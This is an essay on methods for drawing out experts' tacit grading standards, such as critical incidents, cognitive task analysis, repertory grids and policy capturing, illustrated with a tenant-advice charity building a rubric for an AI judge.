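In the spring of 1989, 93 first- and second-level supervisors attended seven workshops. The organisers first showed them some bad incident reports. In one, a supervisor who had to give a briefing "gave it his all" and did a good job. The corrected version explained that higher headquarters had questioned the importance of the section's work. With about an hour's notice, the supervisor gathered facts and figures and presented them clearly to the officials, who later gave the section more responsibility and more posts. Another bad report credited a supervisor with "good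 judgment" in dealing with a man who was making suggestive remarks to a secretary. In the corrected version, the supervisor overheard the remarks once, immediately took the man aside and reprimanded him severely. Only the corrected version gives readers enough detail to disagree about whether the supervisor showed good judgment.

The participants spent about two and a half hours writing and produced 841 incidents, or nine each. Three psychologists independently sorted the first 350 or so, compared their categories and agreed on a common set. They tried that set on the next 250, revised it, did the same with the rest, and ended up with 12 categories. They also cut the incidents to 600, because some were illegible, fragmentary or near-duplicates, some mixed several kinds of behaviour, and the researchers had trouble finding enough judges to read them all.

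In five more workshops, 66 other supervisors judged the incidents. Each was due to read about 160 of the 600, so that at least 16 people judged each one. They placed each incident they read in one of the 12 categories and rated the behaviour from 1 (extremely ineffective) to 9 (extremely effective). The researchers then applied two rules.

The first rule required at least half of the judges to put an incident in the same category, based on what it was about. Judges choosing at random among the 12 categories would pick any given one only about 8% of the time, so half is well above chance. The rule is still lenient, since an incident could pass when nearly half the judges thought it belonged elsewhere. On average, a judge agreed with the majority 84% of the time, and the researchers dropped two who agreed only 53% and 56% of the time. After that, 421 of the 600 incidents passed.

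The second rule required the judges to roughly agree on how good the behaviour was. The researchers kept an incident only if the standard deviation of its ratings, a measure of their spread, was 1.333 or less. An incident rated 5 by half the judges and 7 by the other half would pass, with a standard deviation of about 1, but one rated 4 by half and 7 by half would fail, with about 1.5. The researchers based the limit on how precise they wanted the average rating to be. The standard error of an average, which is its typical error, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of judges. With 16 judges, the limit kept it to at most 1.333/√16, or about 0.33 of a point on the nine-point scale. This rule left 325 incidents.

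The losses varied a good deal between categories, as a selection shows.

| Category | Incidents placed there most often | Passed the category rule | Also passed the spread rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee safety and health | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| Coordinating with superiors and other units | 30 | 26 | 23 |
| Employee morale and motivation | 74 | 52 | 43 |
| Enforcing standards of behaviour | 92 | 78 | 52 |
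| Personal and career counselling | 43 | 33 | 21 |
| Resolving employee conflicts | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| All 12 categories | 562 | 421 | 325 |

The first column adds up to 562 because the judges split evenly between categories on the other 38 incidents.

The researchers used the remaining incidents to revise a set of draft scales, one for each category. Reviewers then pointed out that staying calm under stress was different from showing initiative, so the researchers split the scale that combined them, bringing the total to 13 scales.

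They tried the scales on 53 supervisors, using ratings from each person's immediate boss and from the boss above. Where both had rated the same person, their overall scores correlated at 0.86, which is very high for ratings of this kind, though there were only 33 such cases. The 13 scales were defined separately, but a factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying qualities that could explain a set of scores, found only one. Perhaps supervisors who are good at one part of the job are good at the rest. Or the raters may have formed a general impression and marked every scale to match it, an error known as halo. Sadacca and colleagues warned that halo had probably affected the overall score in an earlier tryout. The charity can't count on 13 carefully defined criteria to produce 13 independent judgments, whether the grader is a person or a model.

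### What the sorting leaves out

At most nine of the 325 surviving incidents (fewer than 3%) described middling work, so at least three of the 12 categories had no middling incident. The researchers therefore wrote most of the middle descriptions themselves, aiming for something between the high and low ones.

The organisers had told people they could describe average performance, but the technique is meant to collect behaviour that made a difference, and people probably remember rescues and disasters better than ordinary afternoons. The spread rule may also have widened the gap. Judges can rate an incident that deserves a 5 too high or too low, but they can only rate one that deserves a 9 too low, so ratings of extreme behaviour tend to bunch together. The researchers gave levels only for incidents that had passed both rules, so their figures can't separate these causes.

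This gap is serious for the charity because it wants its AI judge to separate ordinary drafts that can go out from ordinary drafts that the adviser should read, and that boundary probably lies near the middle of the scale. The judge needs little help to fail a letter that gets the law backwards. An invented midpoint may not help much. "Helps in most situations" can describe a supervisor's work over a year, but a single letter either gives the deadline or doesn't. The obvious remedy is to have the same experts rate a random sample of letters from the files alongside the memorable ones.

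Retranslation also discards whatever the experts disagree about. In the category for enforcing standards of behaviour, 78 incidents passed the first rule because most judges recognised them as cases of discipline, but 26 of those failed the second because the judges differed too much about how well the supervisor had handled them. With conflicts between employees, more than half of the incidents that passed the first rule failed the second. Some of those reports may have lacked detail, but experienced managers also have different standards for handling discipline and quarrels, whereas they mostly agree about safety hazards.

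Dropping these incidents was reasonable for the Army's purpose, because an anchor is useless if one rater reads it as a 3 and another as a 7. But an AI judge will have to score disputed cases too, so I think the discarded incidents are more valuable than the retained ones to someone about to delegate a judgment.

 The charity should keep those incidents and ask someone with authority to rule on them.

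Other parts of the work never produce an incident. Before the workshops, the researchers had drawn up 25 aspects of supervision from earlier studies, including the task inventory. Four were missing from the final scales because the incidents had not covered them enough: protecting classified information, recommending people for jobs and promotion, technical knowledge, and developing one's own skills. Some of these are easy to overlook because people don't report an incident when, for example, classified information stays protected. Sadacca and colleagues took the number of incidents in a category as a rough sign of its importance, but noted that it might only reflect how easily people can observe the behaviour. Comparing the incidents with a task inventory is an easy way to find such omissions.

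### How far to trust the reports and the scales

Morgeson and Campion list 16 possible sources of inaccuracy in job analysis. Some are social, such as pressure to conform or a wish to make one's job look impressive. Others are cognitive, such as information overload, carelessness and the halo effect. Morgeson and Campion expect ratings of abstract qualities to be the least accurate. Rating how much "decision making" a job requires, for example, leaves much more room for bias than stating that a worker changes the fan blades of a jet engine once a week. In their view, many of these errors can occur when people produce material such as critical incidents, and all of them can occur when people rate it.

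Morgeson and Campion's most awkward point for retranslation is that conformity can raise agreement among experts without making them more accurate. If the adviser sits in on the charity's workshop, the volunteers may report the incidents she would choose and rate them as she would. High agreement would then show only that they know her views. The Army's judges worked independently, which reduces this risk, but people who have worked for years in one organisation may still overlook the same things. Morgeson and Campion drew mainly on research from other fields and did not set out to prove that these errors occur in job analysis or to estimate their size. Still, collecting each volunteer's reports and ratings separately, before any discussion, would take the charity almost no extra effort.

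There is less reason to be confident that anchored scales produce better ratings than simple ones. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), pairs of supervisors in two large hospitals rated 24 groups of nurses, using both Smith and Kendall's anchored format and a simpler one with numbered points. Raters agreed slightly more, and were slightly more confident, when they used Smith and Kendall's format. The scales came from another setting, so the study also tested whether they transfer. Hoffman (2012) noted that researchers considered the very large literature on scale design disappointing.

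The evidence from job interviews is more favourable. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview* (Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues, 2017) reports that anchored scales are associated with better prediction of performance, higher reliability and less bias in structured interviews, where every candidate answers the same questions. The difference may arise because an interviewer rates an answer she has just heard, while a supervisor has to summarise months of half-remembered conduct. Grading a letter is closer to the interview, because the grader has the whole letter in front of her. But this is an analogy, and these studies concern human raters. The better reason for the charity to collect incidents is that they help it find out what to put in the rubric, which it needs to know whatever format it chooses.

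### Three incidents from the tenant-advice charity

Suppose the charity asks eight experienced people for times when a reply helped or failed to help a tenant understand her position and act in time. At the Army's rate of nine incidents each, an afternoon would produce about 72. That is below even Flanagan's minimum of 100, so the charity would have to keep adding new ones as they happened. One volunteer writes:

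> A tenant sent us a photo of her court papers and asked what they meant. Our two-page reply explained the process very well, but the form she had to return by the 14th came up only in the last paragraph. She sent it on the 20th, too late for the hearing. When I asked why, she said she had stopped reading after the first page.

The last sentence matters because it connects the outcome to the letter rather than to late post. All eight readers place the incident under "deadlines" and rate it 1 or 2. The incident leads to the criterion "If the tenant must do something by a date, the first paragraph gives the date and the action." This criterion is stricter than the deadline item missing from the earlier rubric. A grader who checked only whether the letter mentioned the deadline would have passed this letter.

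The second incident is a success:

> A landlord offered a tenant £500 to sign a paper and leave on Sunday. The adviser wrote back within the hour and told her not to sign anything and to send us a photo of the paper. Signing it would have ended her tenancy. She didn't sign, and she still lives there.

Seven of the eight readers put this under "preventing irreversible steps", and all of them rate it 8 or 9. The criterion is "If the tenant is about to do something she may be unable to undo, such as signing a document or returning her keys, the reply tells her to wait until an adviser has checked it." A grader can compare new cases with the criterion's two examples.

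The readers disagree about the third:

> A man with eight months' arrears and no defence asked about his chances. We told him he would probably lose the flat and should ask the council about rehousing that day. He rang them, and he also told us he hadn't slept since our email.

Five readers place the incident under "honesty about prospects" and three under "tone", so it passes the Army's first rule. Their ratings are 9, 8, 8, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 3, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.5. The Army would have dropped the incident because of that spread. The charity asks the adviser to decide. She says that the man needed the truth, but that the letter should not have left him to face it alone. Her ruling becomes a criterion that uncontroversial incidents would not have produced: "If the facts make it likely that the tenant will lose, the reply says so, gives one step to take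 that day, and offers a time to talk to an adviser."

With only eight readers, the charity also has to adjust the spread rule, because a standard deviation of 1.333 now gives a standard error of 1.333/√8, or about 0.47. To match the Army's precision, it would have to lower the limit to about 0.94, and more incidents would fail. A small charity may prefer instead to accept less precise ratings and send the widest disagreements to the adviser.

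To fill in the middle of the scale, the charity adds 20 ordinary letters from its files. At the Army researchers' estimate of one to one and a half minutes per incident, reading all 92 items would take each person about two hours. For deadlines, the ratings might lead to this scale:

| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| High | The first paragraph gives the date, the action and how to do it. |
| Middle | The first paragraph gives the date, but the tenant has to read on to find out what to do. |
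| Low | The date is missing, wrong or on the second page. |

The middle anchor describes a draft that an adviser could fix in a minute, the kind the charity wants its AI judge to flag. It comes from a real letter in the files that nobody would have thought to report.

Even a good incident report leaves out part of what the expert did. The report about the £500 offer records what the adviser wrote but does not explain what made her suspicious. The tenant's email had called the paper "just a receipt", and the volunteers who read the email that morning saw nothing wrong. Somebody would have to go through the email with her again and ask what she noticed.

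## Interviewing people about standards they cannot readily state

If an interviewer asked the adviser what made her suspicious of the "receipt", her answer might be wrong or omit the detail that mattered. People often explain their choices with reasons that played no part in them, and when experts describe familiar work, they leave out much of what they do.

### Reasons that played no part in the choice

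*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. If the adviser tends to favour whichever draft she reads second, swapping the order of the drafts would reveal this, but asking for her reasons would not.

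In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these features had made them dislike him, but his coldness had made the features seem irritating. The adviser could make the same mistake with a friendly letter, judging its account of the law to be clear because she liked its tone.

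Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain a reaction infer what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would, rather than recalling what went on in their minds. The reason they give is right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. On this account, the adviser is probably right that she rejects letters promising victory in court, and less reliable about how paragraph length affects her judgment.

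The experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be mistaken, though they add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, since it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research but no experimental programme had continued its work.

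MindBlog's *Choice blindness at the marketplace* (2010) describes a later test of shoppers by some of the same researchers. Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, and the researchers secretly switched the samples before asking about the choice. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. People can evidently discuss a preference without noticing that it is the opposite of the one they expressed a minute earlier.

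### Explaining a preference can change it

Asking people to explain a judgment may change the judgment itself, which can do more harm than a wrong explanation alone. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th in a larger test. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of degree subject. All then rated the jams. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.11 for students who had analysed their reasons and 0.55 for those who had not.

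Wilson and Schooler suggest that people asked for reasons base their judgment on features that are easy to put into words. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Rating many attributes can also make the options look more alike. An adviser who fills in a long scoresheet for each letter may therefore lose some of the clear preference that made her judgment worth recording.

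The experts' ranking is a debatable standard, because a student who prefers the 32nd-ranked jam isn't making a mistake. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues therefore measured people's satisfaction with their own choices. They let 43 women choose a poster to take home. Of the 21 who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 took a Monet or a Van Gogh. Of the 22 who had written down reasons, only 14 did, and the rest chose humorous posters. When the researchers telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choices.

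There are other grounds for caution. In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks note that most of the jam tasters gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so their memories of the tastes may have blurred. In an early version of the study, five people wrote their reasons after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but the group was too small to be conclusive. Students may also lack the words for taste that professional tasters have.

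Explaining their reasons seems less likely to distort people's judgment when they know the subject well. Wilson and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while well-informed people did not. The adviser has years of practice, so explaining herself may not distort her judgment much. Still, it takes no extra work to have her rank the letters first and explain afterwards. If her explanation implies a different ranking, the charity has a record of both.

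### What experts leave out

Experts also forget to mention many steps because they have repeated them so often that they no longer notice them. *Cognitive task analysis* is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide as they work. Researchers in this field have measured how much experts leave out.

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the teaching with a detailed list of steps, for which they had recruited three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, the experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% when prompted using cognitive task analysis.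 In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark report a similar omission rate for complex tasks in general, about 70% of decisions.

Three experts are a small sample, and some of the missing steps may reflect differences in how surgeons operate. But if the figures are roughly right, interviewing only one person risks missing many steps. If each expert independently has a 0.44 probability of mentioning a given step, the chance that at least one of three mentions it is 1 − 0.56³, or about 82%. If prompting raises each expert's probability to 0.66, the chance is 1 − 0.34³, or about 96%. Real experts are likely to overlook some of the same steps, so the actual gains from interviewing more people would be smaller.

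The calculation is also a reason not to keep only what several experts say. Requiring at least two of the three to mention a step would keep about 41% of the steps without prompting and 73% with it. A criterion that only one volunteer mentions may be eccentric, or the others may apply it without thinking. The charity can find out by asking them.

### When a verbal report is reliable

The best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson is Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which argues that people can report what they are attending to, or have just attended to, because it is still in short-term memory. Someone asked about something they never attended to has to infer an answer. Reports are therefore most reliable when they concern a specific case and are given during the task or immediately after it, and least reliable when an interviewer asks, after dozens of cases, "How do you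 do this?"

The two sides interpret a 1931 experiment differently. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hard solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon observe that the people who forgot the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described several steps remembered it. This supports their view that people can report the intermediate steps they attended to. But it does not explain another of Maier's results, which Nisbett and Wilson emphasise. Everyone who saw a useless hint before the useful one credited the useless one.

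Even a reliable report can be incomplete, as Ericsson and Simon's review shows. In one experiment from the 1970s, people learned to sort items into a category and wrote down the rule they were using, in about eight words on average. A week later, they sorted the items again using their written rules, and strangers sorted them using the same rules. The learners' new sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own original sorting. They had known more than they wrote, and they could not recover the rest from the written rule. In earlier experiments, 20–25% of the rules given by successful learners were defective, usually because they were too broad. A charity's rule to "be reassuring" is too broad in the same way, because it also covers letters that reassure a tenant who ought to be alarmed.

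Ericsson and Simon also explain how to tell a remembered process from a plausible story. If someone merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals, that is weak evidence that she remembers doing so. If she immediately names the goals, and they fit what she did, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers them. It is therefore better to ask the adviser "Where were you in the letter when you decided?" than "Did the tone matter?", particularly if she has just put the letter down.

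### Going over one case several times

Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s through work with fire commanders, building on Flanagan's critical incident technique. The interviewer chooses one difficult incident and goes over it several times with the person who handled it, to find out what that person noticed and considered. In the first pass, the person describes the incident without interruption. In the second, they establish the order of events and the points at which the person could have acted differently. The interviewer asks about each of those points in the third pass, and in the last asks what the person would have done if the facts had been different.

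With the tenant's email in front of her, the adviser's interview about the £500 offer might run as follows.

| Pass | Interviewer's question | Adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Account | What happened? | I told her not to sign and asked for a photo of the paper. |
| Timeline | When did you decide? | Before I'd finished the email. It was where she said he'd pay once she'd signed. |
| Deepening | What did that tell you? | You sign a receipt after you get the money. If he needed her name first, it wasn't a receipt. |
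| What if | Suppose he had already paid her? | I'd still have wanted the photo, but I wouldn't have dropped everything. |
| What if | What would a new volunteer have written? | How much notice he has to give. All correct, and she'd have signed. |

The charity's existing criterion on irreversible steps did not help a grader recognise one when the tenant had called the paper "just a receipt". Based on the interview, the charity could add: "If anyone wants the tenant's signature before handing over money, treat the paper as a possible agreement to leave, whatever the tenant or landlord calls it." The adviser may still have invented the point about the order of payment afterwards to explain her reaction. To test this, the charity can find other emails with the same feature and see whether she reacts the same way.

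Her last answer is just as useful, because it describes a wrong reply that looks right. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses this kind of information to test AI models on 223 professional tasks. For each task, it records how an expert would read the situation, the one insight that separates a sound analysis from a plausible mistake, and the mistake itself. A response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. The best of the 16 models tested met all the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks, but the responses that scored zero met roughly half of the other criteria. If the charity's rubric covered only accuracy, layout and tone, the volunteer's letter about notice periods could get a respectable mark too.

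Asking only about difficult incidents misses the middle of the scale, as Flanagan's method does. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, avoided this by asking experts about everyday situations instead of remembered emergencies. The researchers based the scenarios on earlier observations and charted the tasks over time so the experts could see where the tasks overlapped. The charity could similarly take the emails from an ordinary Tuesday and ask the adviser what she would check in each.

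These methods can take a lot of work. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* uses cognitive task analysis to create tools for grading surgery, a purpose close to the charity's. Its interviewers go through an operation step by step, asking for examples of good and bad performance, errors, and the step that matters most to the patient. They typically interview more than 15 experts, and the work takes about three to six months. Militello (2026) describes a simplified set of methods, first published in 1998, for practitioners with no training in cognitive psychology, and a small charity would probably start with those.

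Some evidence suggests that the extra material is worth having. Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, reports that teaching based on these methods increases learning by an average of 45% over teaching based on current task analysis. But the gain may not carry over to grading, because an AI judge has only the criteria and what it learned in training, and can't ask questions or practise as a student can.

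### Comparing replies three at a time

The critical decision method needs an incident in which somebody made a decision, but the adviser also has preferences that she applies to every letter, such as the one behind "it talks to her". The *repertory grid* is a better tool for these. The American psychologist George Kelly introduced it in 1955 to study how people see the others in their lives. Kelly thought that people understand the world through contrasts, which he called constructs, and that someone who cannot list her constructs can still use them to compare cases.

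The interviewer presents three cases and asks the person how two of them are alike but differ from the third. The answer gives both ends of a construct in the person's own words. After several sets of three, the person rates every case on every construct.

Suppose the charity uses five replies it has already discussed. A and B are the two original drafts, C is the letter that gave the court deadline last, D is the reply about the £500, and E is the letter to the man with eight months' arrears. When the adviser compares A, B and D, she says that B and D "tell her what to do today", while A "explains how things work". When she compares A, C and E, she says that E "was written to him" and the other two "could have gone to anyone". The interviewer asks how she can tell, and she points to the facts that E takes from the man's email, which is a much more useful answer for a grader than "it talks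 to her".

Two more sets of three produce two more constructs, and she rates the replies from 1 (left-hand description) to 5 (right-hand description).

| 1 | A | B | C | D | E | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how things work | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Tells her what to do today |
| Could have gone to anyone | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Uses the tenant's own facts |
| Leaves her alone with it | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | Keeps us in touch with her |
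| Leaves later problems for later | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Deals with later problems now |

The last row needs correcting before anyone uses it. Its ratings match the labels, but the adviser doesn't think 5 is the better end for every tenant. A construct only describes how letters differ, so the interviewer has to ask her which end she prefers and in which cases.

Two rows can be compared simply by adding up the differences between their ratings. For five replies rated on a five-point scale, the total can be at most 20. The first two rows differ by only 2 (one point each on A and B), so "what to do today" and "the tenant's own facts" may be one standard under two names, or they may just happen to match in these five replies. To find out, the charity could show her a reply that is full of the tenant's details but doesn't tell the tenant what to do.

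The first and third rows differ by 4 points, 3 of them from Reply E. Without that letter, "tells her what to do today" and "keeps us in touch with her" would look almost identical, and the charity might have merged them. It would then have lost the point of the adviser's ruling that the man should not have had to face the news alone. A grid can only show distinctions that its cases contain, so the charity should include letters that people disagreed about.

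The first and last rows differ by 13. Reversing the last row, so that 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2, reduces the difference to 3. In these letters, urgent instructions and full coverage of later problems are therefore close to opposites, which is the conflict the adviser described when she compared A with B. The grid doesn't show how much of one she would give up for the other. An analyst can examine that trade-off by comparing the weights she states with those her judgments imply.

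### The bottleneck in expert systems

AI developers met the same difficulty half a century ago when they built expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge, usually as hundreds of if–then rules, to problems such as diagnosing infections. They interviewed specialists to get the rules. Progress was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called the process a bottleneck, and the problem became known as "the knowledge acquisition bottleneck." Specialists tended to give textbook rules, then disagree with the conclusions the program drew from them.

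One response was to start from a system's mistake. Randall Davis's 1970s program TEIRESIAS showed a doctor how the medical system MYCIN had reached a conclusion the doctor rejected, and helped the doctor find the faulty or missing rule. Another was to automate the interview, as John Boose did at Boeing in the 1980s with a program that took experts through Kelly's comparisons and turned the resulting grid into rules.

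Language models have removed part of the bottleneck. They can read a rule such as "you sign a receipt after you get the money", so a specialist no longer needs a programmer to translate it into formal logic. But someone still has to help the specialist state the rule.

### Experts and interviewers for AI judges

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers used online guides to draft criteria for an AI judge, found the criteria too generic, and asked teaching experts to improve them in three 90-minute workshops. The experts edited the draft, compared the judge's ratings of chatbot answers with their own views, and then tried the chatbot.

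The experts made the criteria more descriptive and clarified wording and scales where they disagreed with the judge's ratings. But most of their edits were minor, partly because they could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores. Several also lost track of the task and kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot, as one would expect if people find it easier to judge a case than a rule. One had trouble remembering that "the LLM was evaluating the chatbot, and we were evaluating the criteria".

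One developer expected expert help to improve the criteria from six out of ten to "probably nine", but the study did not measure the judge's accuracy before and after the edits. Starting from a draft may also have limited what the experts contributed, because an expert can easily approve a plausible list without realizing that it omits a step she performs automatically.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process closer to Klein's. Over several hundred hours of interviews in different fields, its team showed experts specific AI outputs and asked which cues they noticed, how the outputs compared, and what would have changed their minds. The team then looked for standards and faults that recurred across experts, so that no one person's taste would become the rule. This is sensible, but it could remove good criteria that only one expert managed to put into words.

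There is better evidence that written criteria help a judge once somebody has them. In *iRULER* (2026), two university writing tutors scored essays, and so did language models with and without a rubric. Agreement with the tutors' total scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for the model with the rubric and 0.76 for the model without it. Agreement on individual criteria was lower, at 0.53 to 0.73. Users had defined the rubrics themselves, with no expert interview, so the result does not show whether interviewing would have produced better ones. The tutors also scored by criteria, so some of the agreement may come from the tutors and the model judging the same things, even if those were not what the tutors cared about most.

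Language models can also ask the questions. *SparkMe* (2026) describes a model that conducts semi-structured interviews, adapting them as it goes, on topics that include how far people's work depends on specialised, tacit knowledge. Human raters judged how fully the interviews covered the intended topics, how deeply the interviewer probed, and how accurate its summaries were. An interview could do well on all three measures and still yield poor criteria, because the person may explain their own standards incorrectly and an accurate summary would repeat the error. To learn whether such interviews improve grading, researchers would have to give one AI judge the expert's unaided list and another the criteria from the interview, then compare both judges' verdicts on new work with the expert's.

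A model could interview all eight of the charity's volunteers separately, straight after each had graded a letter, while their memories were fresh. But language models are very good at producing plausible reasons, and Nisbett and Wilson's participants readily accepted plausible reasons as their own. If the model asks, "Did you prefer this letter because it was more empathetic?", a tired volunteer may well say yes. The charity should have the model ask what she noticed and where in the letter she noticed it, and keep her answer in her own words.

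## Inferring a standard from past judgments and from choices

An interviewer, human or machine, collects people's accounts of how they judge, but the charity also has the judgments themselves. The adviser has approved, rewritten or rejected volunteers' drafts for years, and she can rate more on request. With enough of these verdicts, an analyst can work out which weights on the criteria would produce them, and the adviser doesn't have to explain her reasoning.

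### An equation for the adviser's ratings

*Policy capturing* means estimating how a person weighs features of cases from the judgments that person makes. The analyst scores a set of cases on several features, which psychologists call cues, and asks the judge to rate each case. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

Y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Y is the judge's rating, and each x is the case's score on one of the k features. Each weight, b, estimates how much the rating rises when that feature goes up by one and the others stay the same. The error, e, is the part of the rating that the features do not explain, and regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors.

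Suppose a volunteer writes eight legally correct replies to the tenant whose landlord texted her. The replies cover every combination of three features: an action for today (T), advice on later problems such as the arrears (L), and use of the tenant's own facts (F). The adviser marks each reply out of 10.

| Reply | Action for today (T) | Later problems (L) | Tenant's own facts (F) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
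| 1 | No | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 8 |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |

Because each combination appears once, nobody needs a computer for this regression. The four replies with an action for today average 7.25 and the four without one average 3.25, so T has a weight of 4. The same subtraction gives 1 for L and 2 for F:

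Y = 1.75 + 4T + 1L + 2F

For Reply 8 the equation predicts 8.75, and the adviser gave it 9. Overall the equation accounts for 97% of the variance in her ratings, but that figure overstates how well it captures her judgment, because an equation with four fitted numbers will almost always come close to eight ratings. Unlike the repertory grid, the weights show how much she values one quality relative to another. For this tenant, she values one instruction the tenant can act on today four times as much as advice about later problems.

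That rate holds for this tenant only. If the volunteer wrote another eight replies to the tenant with three months' arrears and a court date, L might have a weight of 4. The analyst can put both tenants into one equation by adding a term, 3 × L × H, where H is 1 if the tenant has a hearing date and 0 otherwise. Advice on later problems then adds one point without a hearing and four with one. Psychologists call judgment configural when the weight of one factor depends on another. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors. Both made substantial use of combinations of factors. An analyst who fits only a separate weight for each factor will average over such combinations and may describe a policy that nobody follows.

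Letters from the files pose a different problem, because their features tend to occur together. In the adviser's grid, most of the replies that told a tenant what to do today also used her own facts. When two features are correlated, it is hard to determine by regression which one the adviser is responding to, and the usual indices of importance often disagree. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw weight, in rating points per unit of the feature, because in principle it does not depend on how the features correlate. This weight is still hard to estimate from letters in which the features always occur together. Replies written to order can separate the features, but they will include a few that no adviser would send.

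The weight a judge gives each factor also depends on the question asked. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish general practitioners judged cases of chronic low back pain. Current pain and mobility weighed more when the doctors judged severity, and the patient's motivation weighed more when they judged the risk of future disability. The adviser may likewise weigh a letter's qualities differently when asked "How good is this letter?" than when asked "Could this letter go out as it stands?" The charity should ask her the question the AI judge will have to answer.

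### Brunswik's lens model

The equation describes how the adviser judges, but she may judge badly. The lens model, devised by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, represents a judge and the thing judged in the same way. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains it with physicians who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how severe the disease was. Researchers compared their judgments with how many months each patient survived. The features of the slides stand in the middle, like a lens, with survival related to them on one side and the physician relying on them on the other.

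The analyst fits two regressions to the same cues, one for the judgments and one for the outcomes. An identity known as the lens model equation then breaks down the judge's accuracy:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here r is the correlation between judgments and outcomes. Re measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome. Rs measures how well a weighted sum can predict the judge's ratings, and researchers usually interpret it as her consistency. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, so it is high if the judge's weights are similar to those that best predict the outcome. C is the correlation between the two sums' prediction errors. It is positive when the judge uses predictive information that the sums omit, such as a particular combination of cues or a cue that nobody coded.

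In the charity example, the identity separates three problems that could all be described as "the adviser got it wrong". She may overvalue a friendly tone (low G), or mark more harshly on a Friday afternoon (low Rs). Or the letters may have little influence on whether tenants keep their homes (low Re), which better judgment on her part would not change.

### Equations that outpredict the people they copy

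An equation gives the same answer to the same case every time. If it replaces the judge, Rs becomes 1, the term containing C becomes zero, and accuracy becomes G × Re. The equation is therefore more accurate than the judge whenever her inconsistency lowers her accuracy by more than her unmodelled insight raises it.

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the 11-score personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the equation's predictions with the diagnoses. On average, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The first part of the formula is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or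 0.05. Their sum, 0.29, is close to the psychologists' actual average of 0.28; the difference comes from averaging and rounding. Without the inconsistency, the figure is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31.

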